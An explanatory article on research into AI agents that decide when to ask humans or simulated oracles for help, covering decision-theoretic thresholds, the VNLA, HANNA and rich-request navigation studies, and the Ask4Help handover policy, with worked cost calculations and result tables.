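# How AI agents learn to ask humans for help and to query outside knowledge

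## What it means for an agent to ask for help

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by choosing one action after another, as a robot does when it fetches a cup or a language model does when it books a trip. Sooner or later it meets a situation it cannot handle. The instructions may leave something out, or the agent may be bad at the next step. It can carry on anyway, stop, or ask someone who might do better. Research on help-requesting agents covers how an agent decides whether a request is worth making, what it puts in the request, and what it does with the reply.

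A helper is whoever or whatever answers the agent, such as a person, a larger model or a database. An expert is a helper that can do the task itself and act in the agent's place. A knowledge source is a store that returns facts but takes no part in the task. In experiments, the helper is often an oracle, a simulated helper with privileged information such as the full map of a building or the correct answer. Unlike people, an oracle is cheap, consistent and always available.

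### Asking as one more action

The standard mathematical description of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

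All this assumes that the agent can see the state, but a robot outside a closed door can't see what is behind it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques from operations research to this harder, partially observable problem. The agent gets only observations, which are evidence about the state. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises it after every observation. Its policy maps beliefs to actions. An action can therefore be worth taking purely for the information it provides, such as looking round the door or asking someone what is behind it.

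The framework therefore treats asking for help as an extra action, "ask". *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a general framework for assistants that offer help unprompted, defines the value of asking a question *q* as the immediate reward of asking plus the discounted value of continuing from the belief that the answer would produce, averaged over the possible answers according to their probability. The immediate reward is normally negative, since a question bothers someone. *Value of Information* (2026) turns the same idea into a rule for language-model agents. For each question, the agent computes the expected utility of its best action after an answer, then subtracts the expected utility of its best action now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

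To calculate the value of asking, an agent needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to estimate. *Value of Information* uses a language model to simulate the replies, so the calculation is only as accurate as the simulation. If the agent simulates a careful, well-informed user but the real user is careless, it will overestimate the value of asking and ask too often.

### Early systems, and the difference from active learning

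The idea is older than language models. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites Eric Horvitz, who in 1999 advocated using decision theory to decide when a program should act and when it should engage its user. It also cites Scerri and colleagues, who in 2002 modelled revisable transfers of control to people whose response times were uncertain.

*Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), from Facebook, describes an early agent that learned from reward whether to ask for help. The researchers built a simulator in which a program answers a teacher's questions about films. They made the task harder in various ways, such as misspelling words in the question or hiding facts the program needed. Before answering, the program could ask the teacher one question. It earned +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one,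 minus a penalty for asking that the researchers varied between 0 and 2. Programs with flawed inputs always asked when the penalty was small and asked less as it rose. Programs with good inputs stopped asking at lower penalties. This is what one would hope for, though the simulated teacher always gave an appropriate reply.

The same experiments show why asking during a task differs from active learning. In active learning, a system chooses which examples a person should label to improve its training, and the questions stop when training ends. An agent that asks during a task uses the answer to complete that task, and it may not retain what it was told. Li and colleagues trained programs with and without the ability to ask, then tested them both ways. On misspelled questions, a program that never asked reached 75.4% accuracy, and one that could ask in both training and testing reached 88.9%.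 A program that could ask in training but not in testing fell to 64.0%, and Li and colleagues compare it to a student who has come to depend on the teacher.

In several systems, the learner asks for help during training. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) combines a teacher's demonstrations with the learner's own exploration, and the learner tells the teacher how much reward it expects to obtain. In *Ask-AC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the learner initiates exchanges with its advisor, whereas earlier schemes relied on constant monitoring or fixed rules.

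Help that improves an agent's performance on a task can slow its learning. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?*, Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) had a simple learner play the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle while an expert made every second move. When the learner was untrained, the expert's moves cut the length of a game from the order of a hundred moves to the order of ten. But with the expert playing, the learner needed 3,000 games to reach the optimal solution, compared with 1,000 when it played alone, because the expert's perfect moves kept it away from positions it had to explore.

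### Four design choices

Anyone who builds a help-requesting agent has to settle when it asks, what it asks, what comes back and when the help ends.

An agent's help-requesting policy is its rule for when to ask, and it can be fixed or learned. Playing every second move is a fixed schedule. In another version of the Hanoi experiment, the learner asked whenever the estimated value of its best move fell below a threshold, so it asked constantly at first and then less and less. Li and colleagues' program learned its policy from the rewards. *Learning When and What to Ask* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) uses a single framework to learn both when to ask and what to ask for.

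Deciding what to ask is difficult. *Ask on Demand* (2026), a method by which agents working in parallel question one another, splits each request into the missing fact, what the requester already knows, and the decision that depends on the answer, so that the reply can address that decision. When models decide for themselves what to ask, their questions are less useful. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites for simulated users, the models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out, while 53% asked about something the user had already stated.

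When a robot looking for a mug asks for help, the helper can state a fact (the mugs are in the kitchen), choose among options the robot offers, set a subgoal (get to the end of the corridor first), name the next action, or take over the controls altogether. The later kinds of help in this list generally require less understanding from the agent but more work and access from the helper.

Even when a person can easily supply a fact, the agent may struggle to use it. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested vision-language models that could ask a scripted human why a simulated robot had failed. When the reply named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right cause in 78.8% of cases, compared with 53.8% when the reply gave the same information in ordinary speech ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"). Another model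 dropped from 77.1% to 48.0%, while two others did about equally well with either wording. Replies can also be incomplete. In *Ask on Demand*, the agent that receives a question may give a partial answer or indicate that it has none.

When an agent asks for a single fact, the help ends with the answer, but when it hands over control, the designer needs a rule for when the expert gives it back. The Hanoi expert made one move and gave the game back, but a designer could also let the expert continue for a fixed number of steps or until the task is over. A request may also end before any reply arrives. In the model that Wang and colleagues analyse, an agent keeps searching its records while it waits, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

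### Three ways to limit requests

If the helper is good and asking carries no penalty, the agent's best policy is to ask all the time, but an agent that does this is not very useful. Designers therefore limit requests in one of three ways.

A query cost is a penalty that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward each time it uses help. A request budget is a fixed maximum number of requests per task, so the agent must also consider whether to save a request for when it needs help more. Li and colleagues used both, penalizing the question and allowing at most one. The remaining approach sets a target success rate and lets the system ask as often as needed to reach it. The robot planner KnowNo does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

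Of these limits, a budget caps the number of requests without guaranteeing success, while a guaranteed success rate leaves the number of requests open. A query cost fixes neither, and it requires the designer to decide how many units of reward a minute of someone's attention is worth. A single cost may not be enough. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assigns separate costs to the question and the answer, while Wang and colleagues separate the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task. In their accounting, a withdrawn question still counts as an interruption but adds no answering time.

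### When a request is worth making

The central trade-off fits in one line. Suppose the agent succeeds alone with probability *p* and the helper succeeds with probability *e*. Success is worth 1, failure 0, and asking costs *c*. Acting alone is worth *p* on average and asking is worth *e* − *c*, so the agent should ask when

*e* − *c* > *p*.

Let *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2. If the helper succeeds 95% of the time, asking is worth 0.75 and the agent should ask. If the helper succeeds only 70% of the time, asking is worth 0.5 and the agent should go ahead alone. The two options are equally good when the helper succeeds 80% of the time. The agent's own chance of failing is 40% in every case, so a rule like "ask when confidence is low", which considers only the agent's uncertainty, can be right with one helper and wrong with another.

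Pathak and Krishna work through a fuller version in which the helper may be useless or mistaken. After a failure, the robot diagnoses the cause and applies the matching repair. A correct repair costs 1 and a wrong one 11 in all (10 to carry it out, undo it and start over, then 1 for the correct repair). A question costs 3. The human names the true cause with probability 0.80, says nothing useful with probability 0.15 and names a wrong cause with probability 0.05. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, then

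- acting has an expected cost of 11 − 10*p*;
- asking has an expected cost of 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11, which comes to 6 − 1.5*p*.

Acting and asking have the same expected cost when *p*, the robot's chance of being right, is about 0.59. For a robot that is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the helper is worse, giving a true answer half the time and a wrong one 35% of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to 9 − 1.5*p* and the threshold falls to about 0.24. The robot that is right 40% of the time should then act without asking.

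Models do not follow this logic unaided. Pathak and Krishna told six open models the costs and varied the cost of a question from 1 to 10. Some models asked in every episode at every cost. Llama-3.2 asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when asking was clearly the better choice. The models' stated confidence did not help either. On one type of failure, Qwen2.5-VL always gave 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The models were small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and were tested on 35 or 36 episodes per failure type, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

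How often current agents ask depends heavily on the task. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78% of cases when users wanted to review an action first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% when users told them to go ahead. Questions were much rarer on information tasks, where users' omissions were concentrated. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases. These low rates don't show that agents should ask more on such tasks, because the simulated users were poor helpers. About 9% of their answers contradicted the task, and runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year was meant and the users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent that did not ask got it right.

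Whether an agent should ask for help also depends on whether the missing fact matters, which is separate from how often the agent or the person it asks is correct. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses planning problems that a solver can optimise, and measures the importance of each hidden fact by the loss that can arise if the agent never learns it. Some of these facts leave the best plan unchanged, so an agent can be very uncertain about one of them and still have no reason to ask.

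Time also affects when an agent should ask for help. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while the work continues. If several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. On 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounted for these delays cut costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

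### What can be hidden about a helper

The inequality needs a value for *e*. Pathak and Krishna could set it to 0.80 because they had programmed the simulated human themselves. A deployed agent may lack four kinds of knowledge about its helper, and each gap causes a different problem.

The helper may be a black-box expert, meaning that the agent cannot read its parameters, confidence or reasoning. Every human expert is a black box in this sense. By itself, this does little harm to the agent's decision about whether to ask, because the inequality depends on how often the helper succeeds, which the agent can estimate from a record of past attempts.

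The helper's behaviour before deployment may also be hidden, leaving the agent with no record of it. The agent then already needs help when it first meets the helper, as in the benchmark YRC-Bench. Researchers on multi-agent systems call a related problem ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with partners without prior coordination.

Even an agent with a long record of a helper's past answers may not know how skilled or available the helper is at a given moment, because the record gives only an average. A helper might succeed 95% of the time when attentive and 45% when distracted, and be distracted half the time. The average is 70%, so the agent in the example above, with *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, would never ask. If it could see which state the helper was in, it would ask whenever the helper was attentive and gain 0.15 each time. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*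 (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing a decision to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Most formal models assume that this problem doesn't arise. Wang and colleagues allow for a person who is only sometimes available, but they assume that the probability is known and that every answer is correct.

Finally, the helper's intentions may be hidden. Mirsky and colleagues draw on models of trust that separate a partner's competence from its willingness to cooperate, and they note that a partner can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. A skilled helper with other aims may therefore be worse than a clumsy one that means well. They discuss reputation as one remedy, combining direct experience of a partner with reports from third parties. An agent meeting its helper for the first time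 has no direct experience of it, and must also decide how far to trust the third parties.

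## Navigation agents that learn when to ask for directions

Navigation is convenient for studying requests for help because a simulator with a map of the building can work out the right directions from any spot. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a task, called VNLA. A person tells the agent to find an object in a certain kind of room. The agent sees only the images from its own camera and has no map or reading of its position. An advisor is present throughout, but the agent has a request budget that lets it ask for help only a few times per task.

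Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the task with an agent that has to "find a towel in the kitchen". There are two towels in front of it, but it is in a bathroom, so it moves on and soon gets lost. It asks for help, and the advisor replies "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". This brings the agent closer to the kitchen, but it is still unsure and uses its last request. It follows the new directions until it sees a kitchen towel, then walks to it without more help.

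The simulator uses Matterport3D, a collection of 90 scanned residential buildings, and the agent moves between fixed camera positions less than 5 metres apart. It has six actions: turn the camera left, right, up or down by 30 degrees, go forward, and stop. It succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of a target position, whether or not it is facing the object. The forward action gives the agent help it didn't ask for, because it leads to the next position on the shortest path to the goal whenever that position is within 30 degrees of the centre of the view, even if another position is closer to the centre. Every agent in the study gets this help, so it doesn't favour the ones that ask, but it probably inflates all the success rates.

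The agent's budget of help requests depends on the time allowed. Each answer describes the next *k* best actions, and the budget is *B* = *τT*/*k*, where *T* is the number of steps allowed and *τ* is the share of those steps that the agent may spend under guidance. Nguyen and colleagues used *k* = 4 and *τ* = 0.4, so a 20-step task allows two requests. A 25-step task, the longest they allowed, gives 2.5, which the program randomly rounds to two or three.

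### Two policies and their teachers

The agent has a navigation policy, which chooses its movements, and a help-requesting policy, which chooses between "request" and "do nothing". Each is a neural network, and at every step they take turns:

1. The navigation network makes a tentative choice, in the form of a probability for each of the six actions.
2. The help-requesting network receives these probabilities, the camera image, the navigation network's internal state and the remaining budget, and decides whether to ask.
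3. If it asks, the advisor's directions go in front of the original instruction, so that the agent now reads something like "turn 60 degrees right, go forward 2 steps, find a towel in the kitchen".
4. The navigation network runs again on the new text and makes its final choice.

Both networks learn by imitation. A teacher labels situations with the correct action, and the network learns to reproduce the labels. The teachers have the full map and are present only during training. The navigation teacher always gives the next action on the shortest path. The advisor is present both during training and in use. When the agent asks for help, the advisor takes the next four actions the navigation teacher would give and puts them into stock phrases.

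Nguyen and colleagues call this arrangement imitation learning with indirect intervention. In a direct intervention, a person takes control from the agent, for example by taking the steering wheel of a self-driving car. In an indirect intervention, the person only gives the agent information, for example by telling the car to stop. The agent may misunderstand the words, an error that cannot occur when the person takes control.

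Labelling the right movement is easy with a map, but labelling the right moment to ask is much harder. The best moment depends on what the navigation network can manage by itself, and that changes throughout training. Nguyen and colleagues therefore wrote a help-requesting teacher by hand. It labels a step as worth a request when any of these conditions holds:

- **Off course:** the agent is more than 8 metres from the shortest path.
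- **Undecided:** the agent's action probabilities are close to uniform.
- **Stuck:** the agent has stayed in the same position for the last nine steps.
- **Budget to spare:** the agent has at least as many requests left as steps.
- **Overshooting:** the agent is at the goal, but its most probable action is to go forward.

The test for indecision uses the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is largest when all the actions are equally likely. The agent counts as undecided when its entropy is less than 1.0 below that maximum. With natural logarithms and six actions, an agent that splits its probability evenly between two of them is log 6 − log 2 = 1.10 below the maximum, so it doesn't count as undecided. An even split among three actions reduces the gap to 0.69, which is small enough to count.

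The tests for being off course and for overshooting need the map, which the agent will not have once deployed, so the help-requesting network has to learn to guess their results from what the agent sees. The other three tests use only information the agent already has.

### Why the agent copies the teacher after asking

Agents learn by imitation in two standard ways. In behaviour cloning, the teacher's actions move the agent, and the agent learns to predict them. This is simple, but the agent sees only positions on the teacher's path, so it gets no practice in recovering from mistakes. In interactive imitation learning, the agent chooses its own moves, and the teacher labels each position it reaches with the best action.

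VNLA trains the navigation network interactively until the agent asks for help, because after that point interactive training could teach the agent to ignore the directions it receives. Suppose the advisor says "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right. The directions now lead the wrong way but remain in the text the agent reads, while the navigation teacher computes a new shortest path and recommends a different action. If the agent learns from the teacher's labels in such cases, it learns that directions are a poor guide to the correct action. This would be a problem in use, when the teacher is gone and the directions are the only help the agent has.

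Nguyen and colleagues solve this by letting the teacher's actions move the agent for the four steps after each request, after which the agent chooses its own moves again. The agent cannot stray from the directions during those steps, so the directions and the teacher always agree. But it also never practises recovering from directions it has misread, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge and leave to later work.

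### How much the timing of requests matters

ASKNAV, the data set for the task, has 94,798 training tasks in 61 buildings, with 289 kinds of object and 26 kinds of room. It also has two test sets of about 5,000 tasks each. The "seen" set has new tasks in the training buildings, and the "unseen" set has tasks in buildings the agent has never entered.

Nguyen and colleagues compared five ways of asking for help, and each agent used the same one in training and testing. The agent that never asks therefore learned to do without help, unlike Li and colleagues' film-question program, which had a teacher only during training.

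| When the agent asks | Success, seen buildings | Success, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At the start, until the budget is gone | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When the learned policy says so | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the help-requesting teacher says so | 52.3% | 35.0% |

The learned policy's success rate is 9.1 percentage points higher than random asking's in seen buildings and 9.5 points higher in unseen ones. Its lead over never asking is 23.7 and 28.1 points. Nguyen and colleagues summarise these differences as 9–10% and 24–28%, but the relative gains are larger. In unseen buildings, the learned policy succeeds 38% more often than random asking and more than five times as often as never asking. The random policy has the same budget, so the gap of about nine points between the two comes from better timing, while most of the benefit over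 never asking comes from having directions at all.

The agent may not have needed to learn when to ask. When the help-requesting teacher used only the tests for being undecided, being stuck and having budget to spare, success was 51.9% in seen buildings and 35.5% in unseen ones, about the same as with all five tests. A designer could program those three tests directly instead of training a network to imitate them. With only the other two tests, which need the map, success in unseen buildings stayed between 5.6% and 8.8%, hardly better than never asking. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of buildings. By the end of training, the agent had memorised its examples and rarely went wrong, so it saw few cases in which it should have asked.

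They also tested whether having to interpret directions hurt the agent's performance. In one version, the advisor took over the controls for the four steps and gave no directions. That agent reached 51.1% in seen buildings and 32.2% in unseen ones, slightly less than the standard agent, which had to act on the directions itself. When the advisor took over and also gave directions, the results matched the standard agent's. Directions therefore worked as well as a handover of control in this task, though they were easier to interpret because they came from a handful of stock phrases.

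### An advisor that knows everything

Nguyen and colleagues say in a footnote that, for simplicity, they assume an advisor with "perfect knowledge of the environment, the agent, and the task", but that a helper needs only some advantage over the agent, such as more experience navigating indoors. This weaker requirement reasonably describes real helpers, but several parts of the method depend on the perfect advisor.

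Copying the teacher after a request works because the advisor's directions are the same as the teacher's actions. If the advisor were sometimes wrong, the directions would conflict with those actions from the first step, and the agent would learn either to distrust all directions or to follow bad ones.

The tests for when to ask also don't depend on the helper, only on the agent's path, indecision and budget. In the inequality *e* − *c* > *p*, this amounts to holding the helper's chance of being right, *e*, constant, so only the agent's own chance, *p*, matters. If a helper knew the ground floor well and the upper floor badly, an agent using these tests would still ask as often upstairs as downstairs.

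Finally, the agent doesn't have to say what it needs. It only signals for help, and the advisor works out the rest from the map. *DialNav* (2025), a later task in which a navigator and a remote guide talk to each other, objects to all-knowing guides in general on these grounds, because the content of a question hardly matters if a vague "help" gets a perfect reply.

The shortest path also gives VNLA a single correct answer, which many tasks lack. Shen, Bis and colleagues (2023) point out in *ELBA* that a person can do household jobs such as boiling a potato in several equally good ways, so no oracle can name the one right next action. When its uncertainty passes a threshold, their agent asks about subgoals and objects as well as directions. It asked 57% fewer questions per task than an agent that asked at fixed intervals.

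### HANNA: helpers in certain places

Nguyen and Daumé (2019), in *Help, Anna!*, relaxed the assumption that help is available everywhere. In their simulator, HANNA, the agent must still find an object in a Matterport3D building, but the helpers stand at particular points and notice the agent only when it comes within 2 metres. A lost agent may therefore have to walk some way before it can ask.

The helpers also know less, as each is familiar only with certain routes that start from where it stands. When the agent asks for help, the helper picks the route that passes closest to the target and the best point to leave it. It replies with written directions for the route (one set begins "Enter the bedroom and turn left immediately") and a picture of the view at the leaving point. When the agent leaves the route, it receives a picture of the goal nearest to that point. Nguyen and Daumé compare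 this to travelling by subway, where passengers ride part of a line, get off, walk a little and change to another.

The directions are in ordinary language because they come from an existing collection of 21,567 instructions that people wrote for routes in these buildings. But the helpers still never send the agent the wrong way, because the simulator chooses the route using the true distances to the target. Their directions may not take the agent all the way there.

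HANNA has no request budget, so the training has to teach restraint. The help-requesting teacher labels a step as worth a request if the agent is lost, or if it is uncertain and about to make a wrong move, provided that it hasn't already asked at that spot. The agent counts as lost if it never gets closer to its target from that step on. This can't be known mid-walk, so the teacher labels every step after the agent has finished. VNLA, by contrast, counted an agent 8 metres off course as needing help even if it was about to find its own way back. HANNA's agent also learns to predict which of the teacher's conditions hold.

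Nguyen and Daumé added a penalty for repeating mistakes. Let *a*\* be the action that the teacher recommends, π(*a*) the probability that the agent gives to action *a*, and *W* the set of wrong actions that the agent has already taken at this spot while following the same instruction. Training minimises

−log π(*a*\*) + *α* × (the average of log π(*a*) over the actions in *W*).

The first term falls as the correct action becomes more probable, and the second as the old mistakes become less probable. An agent that has twice turned into the same dead end therefore learns to try something else, even before it has learned the right move. The weight *α* was 1 for the main agent.

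HANNA also lets the agent choose its own movements throughout training, whereas in VNLA the teacher takes control after a request. A VNLA subgoal is a sequence of movements, which stops making sense after one wrong turn. A HANNA subtask is to reach a particular place, so the teacher can still label the shortest path there after the agent makes a mistake.

The results below come from an appendix, and Nguyen and Daumé recommend them over those in their main text. In the original evaluation, the program ran tasks in batches, and whenever one agent cleared its short-term memory, all the others in the batch did too. This raised success by 1–2% and made the results depend on which tasks shared a batch. For the appendix, the program ran one task at a time.

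| When the agent asks | Success, seen buildings | Requests per task | Success, unseen buildings | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.2% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 |
| At random, one step in five | 78.4% | 4.1 | 36.0% | 6.6 |
| After every five steps of walking | 86.6% | 3.5 | 33.6% | 7.1 |
| When the learned policy says so | 86.7% | 2.7 | 45.4% | 4.4 |
| Learned policy, directions followed perfectly | 90.2% | 2.4 | 79.0% | 3.0 |

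In familiar buildings, asking every five steps works as well as the learned policy but takes more requests. In new buildings, the learned policy's success rate is 9.5 points higher than that of random asking and 11.8 points higher than that of the fixed schedule, again with fewer requests. The last row of the table shows that the agent would have succeeded in 79% of tasks in new buildings if it had carried out its directions perfectly. Its failure to follow ordinary language lowered its success rate by over 30 points, several times the gain from better timing. An agent that received only the pictures did even worse, at 29.9%.

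In unseen buildings, the penalty for repeated mistakes cut the share of steps on which the agent repeated a wrong move from 25.2% to 20.5%. It also cut the share of requests for help made at a spot the agent had already visited during the same task from 39.9% to 10.8%. The agent's success rate rose from 41.9% to 45.4%.

Teaching the agent to predict why it needed help had a mixed effect. On the validation tasks, removing this part of the training lowered success in seen buildings from 86.1% to 69.5%. In unseen buildings, success did not change, but the agent asked for help 8.1 times per task instead of 4.5. Nguyen and Daumé suspect that learning to navigate conflicts with learning to ask for help, because an agent that navigates better gets into trouble less often, which leaves the help-requesting policy fewer examples to learn from. VNLA's agent had the same shortage of examples.

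### Choosing what to ask about

In both VNLA and HANNA, the agent decides when to ask but not what to ask for. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021; earlier titled *Learning When and What to Ask*) lets the agent choose between requesting a better description of where it is, a better description of its goal, or a subgoal that is easier to reach. At each step, the agent makes one of these requests, moves once, or declares the current goal finished.

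Suppose the agent has to find a rice cooker, an object it doesn't know. If it asks about the goal, it might learn that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. If it can't tell which room it is in, it can ask about its position and might learn that it is in the living room, next to a couch. If the kitchen is still too far, it can ask for a subgoal and might be told to go to a statue in the hallway first. The agent keeps its goals in a stack. It puts a new subgoal on top, and when it declares that subgoal finished, it returns to the goal underneath.

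Every reply is a description in the format that the agent's navigation policy already takes as input. This lets the helper supply more than a bare instruction, but a reply helps only if the policy could have used the same information from the agent's own sensors.

Unlike the earlier systems, this agent has no teacher to show it how to make requests. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé argue that copying people's questions would not work well, because people ask for information that they lack themselves, and a robot may lack different information. Hardly anyone asks "what objects are next to me?", for example, but a robot with poor vision may need to. The agent is therefore trained by reinforcement learning, using only penalties. Each movement and each request carries a penalty of 0.01, and stopping carries a penalty equal to the number of moves that still separate the agent from its goal.

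To create a need for help, the researchers first trained the navigation policy on rich descriptions of each location, with the room's name and up to 20 nearby objects. They then fixed that policy and gave it poorer descriptions, which left out the current room's name and all objects except the 100 most common kinds. This imitates a robot whose perception gets worse when it leaves the simulator, though the agent always works from lists of features, not images. The helper has none of the restrictions it had in HANNA. It is always present and knows the agent's position, the goal and the best route.

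The tests covered familiar buildings with a new starting room, familiar buildings with a new kind of object, and new buildings. The request counts in the table are averages over all tasks.

| What the agent asks | New start | New object | New building | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Goal, once | 67.2% | 56.6% | 9.7% | 1.0 |
| Position, at every step | 77.9% | 30.6% | 4.1% | 12.0 |
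| Goal once, position at every step | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% | 12.0 |
| Goal first, then the learned mix at random times | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 4.7 |
| Learned policy | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% | 4.8 |

Facts about the agent's position are useful in buildings it knows, where it can connect them with what it has learned, but nearly useless in new buildings, where subgoals help most. The learned policy asks about the goal at most once, in the first step. It requests subgoals mostly in the middle of a task, and about 3.5 times as often in new buildings as when only the object is new. In new buildings, it scores 7.1 points higher than a policy with almost the same mix of requests because it times each type of request better.

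The policy still doesn't minimize its own penalties. When only the starting room is new, an agent that asks about the goal once and about its position at every step has a success rate 12 percentage points higher. Its seven or so extra requests add 0.07 in total, while each failure adds at least 1, so making those requests would have lowered the total penalty. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé found a related fault when they let the agent request subgoals of subgoals. On validation tasks, success in new buildings rose from 21.6% to 33.5%, but with a new starting room it fell from 86.9% to 83.2%, because the agent overestimated the value of subgoals and asked for more than it needed.

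In one further experiment, the researchers trained the agent with an "uncooperative" helper that ignored which of the three kinds of request the agent made and answered one at random. Success in new buildings dropped from 19.8% to 16.1%, and requests rose to 6.9 per task. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing an unreliable helper, though every answer is still true and may only be the answer to a different question. In another experiment, an agent that always reached its subgoals succeeded in 92.6% of tasks in new buildings. As in HANNA, failing to carry out instructions lowers the agent's success far more than asking badly does.

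### Navigation since the language models

These three systems, presented at conferences in 2019 and 2022, come from a period when researchers trained small networks for a single task. Training took about 17 hours on one graphics card for VNLA's agent and about nine for HANNA's. Navigation agents of 2025 and 2026 often start from large multimodal models, which already read ordinary language and recognise most household objects. This has moved research on asking for help in several directions.

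Some newer systems ask about the target rather than the route. A person who asks for "the mug" may have a particular mug in mind, and directions to the kitchen don't identify which one. *SAIN* (2026), a system for mobile robots, groups VNLA with work that treats help as low-level guidance and contrasts it with systems that ask which object the person means. VNLA's directions were useful for four steps, whereas *SAIN* keeps the answers it gets, recording those about the route on its map and using those about the target as evidence for or against each candidate object.

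*Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLIFE, an agent whose tools include asking questions, walking to a point in the image, inspecting an object and searching its memory. The model writes its own questions and can ask for practical help as well as information, for instance when something blocks its way. It stores the dialogue with the place where it happened. EVOLIFE reached its goal in every episode of four 100-episode test sets, with an average of 1.87 interactions per episode. This result reflects the whole system, not just the questions. When the agent returned to buildings with its memory intact, a score that combines success with the directness of the route rose from 82.2% to 93.3%.

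Other work has returned to fixed rules for when to ask, and uses a model only to write the question. *Talk2Escape* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor to existing navigation agents without further training. The monitor triggers a request for help when the agent is moving away from the goal, or when it has been within half a metre of the same spot at least three times, much like VNLA's test for being stuck. A multimodal model then uses the camera images to write a question that mentions visible landmarks, such as a sofa at an intersection. On 100 sampled episodes of a standard test, the monitor raised the success rate of the GTA agent from 48.8% to 66.0%, according to the paper's abstract (the results table gives 72.0%, but two of its columns seem to be swapped). The researchers also ran the system on a four-legged robot.

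The simulated helper in *Talk2Escape* is as well informed as VNLA's advisor. It uses the agent's position to calculate the goal's direction and distance, and replies with these, so the wording of the question has no effect on the answer. The monitor also relies on privileged information, because it uses the distance to the goal to detect when the agent is moving away from it. VNLA used tests of this kind only to label training examples, and its agent ran without them after training. *Talk2Escape* uses the test to help decide when to ask, so on a robot in an unmapped building, someone would have to supply the distance or turn the test off.

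## Ask4Help: a learned policy for handing control to an expert

HANNA's agent often failed to follow the directions it was given, which cannot happen when an expert takes over the controls. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of help with simulated household robots. The team trained an agent of an existing design, froze it, and added a small second network that decides at every step whether the agent or an expert chooses the next action. In an example published with the code, a robot looking for a laptop can't get past a chair. The second network hands control to the expert, which steers the robot round the chair, and the robot completes its task.

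Other designers had added "ask" to the agent's list of actions, which requires retraining the whole agent. Singh and colleagues wanted a policy for requesting help that designers could add to an already trained agent with much less data and computation.

### What the policy sees

The agent is EmbCLIP, which had the best published results on both of the study's tasks in 2022. It processes each camera image and passes the result to a recurrent unit, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. The unit's hidden state is a list of numbers that summarises the task so far. Singh and colleagues call this the agent's beliefs, although it doesn't assign an explicit probability to each state of the world.

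The Ask4Help policy receives this hidden state and a code for the user's preferences, passes them through its own recurrent unit, and outputs either "Agent" or "Expert". It gets no camera image and no information about the expert. Training changes only the new policy and leaves the agent's weights as they are. The method still requires access to the agent's hidden state, so it can't be used with agents that a company offers only through an interface that returns actions.

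Singh and colleagues trained EmbCLIP on 75% of the training scenes and the Ask4Help policy on the rest, to simulate a user who buys an agent and has a little new data. The split probably also avoids VNLA's shortage of cases that call for help, because the agent hasn't memorised the scenes used to train the policy. For object navigation, the policy trained on 15 scenes. With only six, the success rate fell by about 2%.

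### Three penalties and one dial

The policy learns by reinforcement learning, and for object navigation its reward consists only of penalties:

- 10 for failing the task;
- 1 for the first request in a task;
- 0.01 for each step the expert takes.

The penalty for the first request is as large as the penalty for 100 expert steps. Singh and colleagues assume that the main burden on a person is being interrupted, and that someone who is already helping can give another action with very little extra effort.

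If the expert takes 17 steps, the average in the experiments, the penalty for help is 1.17. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, asking is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 1.17/10, or about 12 percentage points. This is the inequality *e* − *c* > *p* again, with *c* = 0.117.

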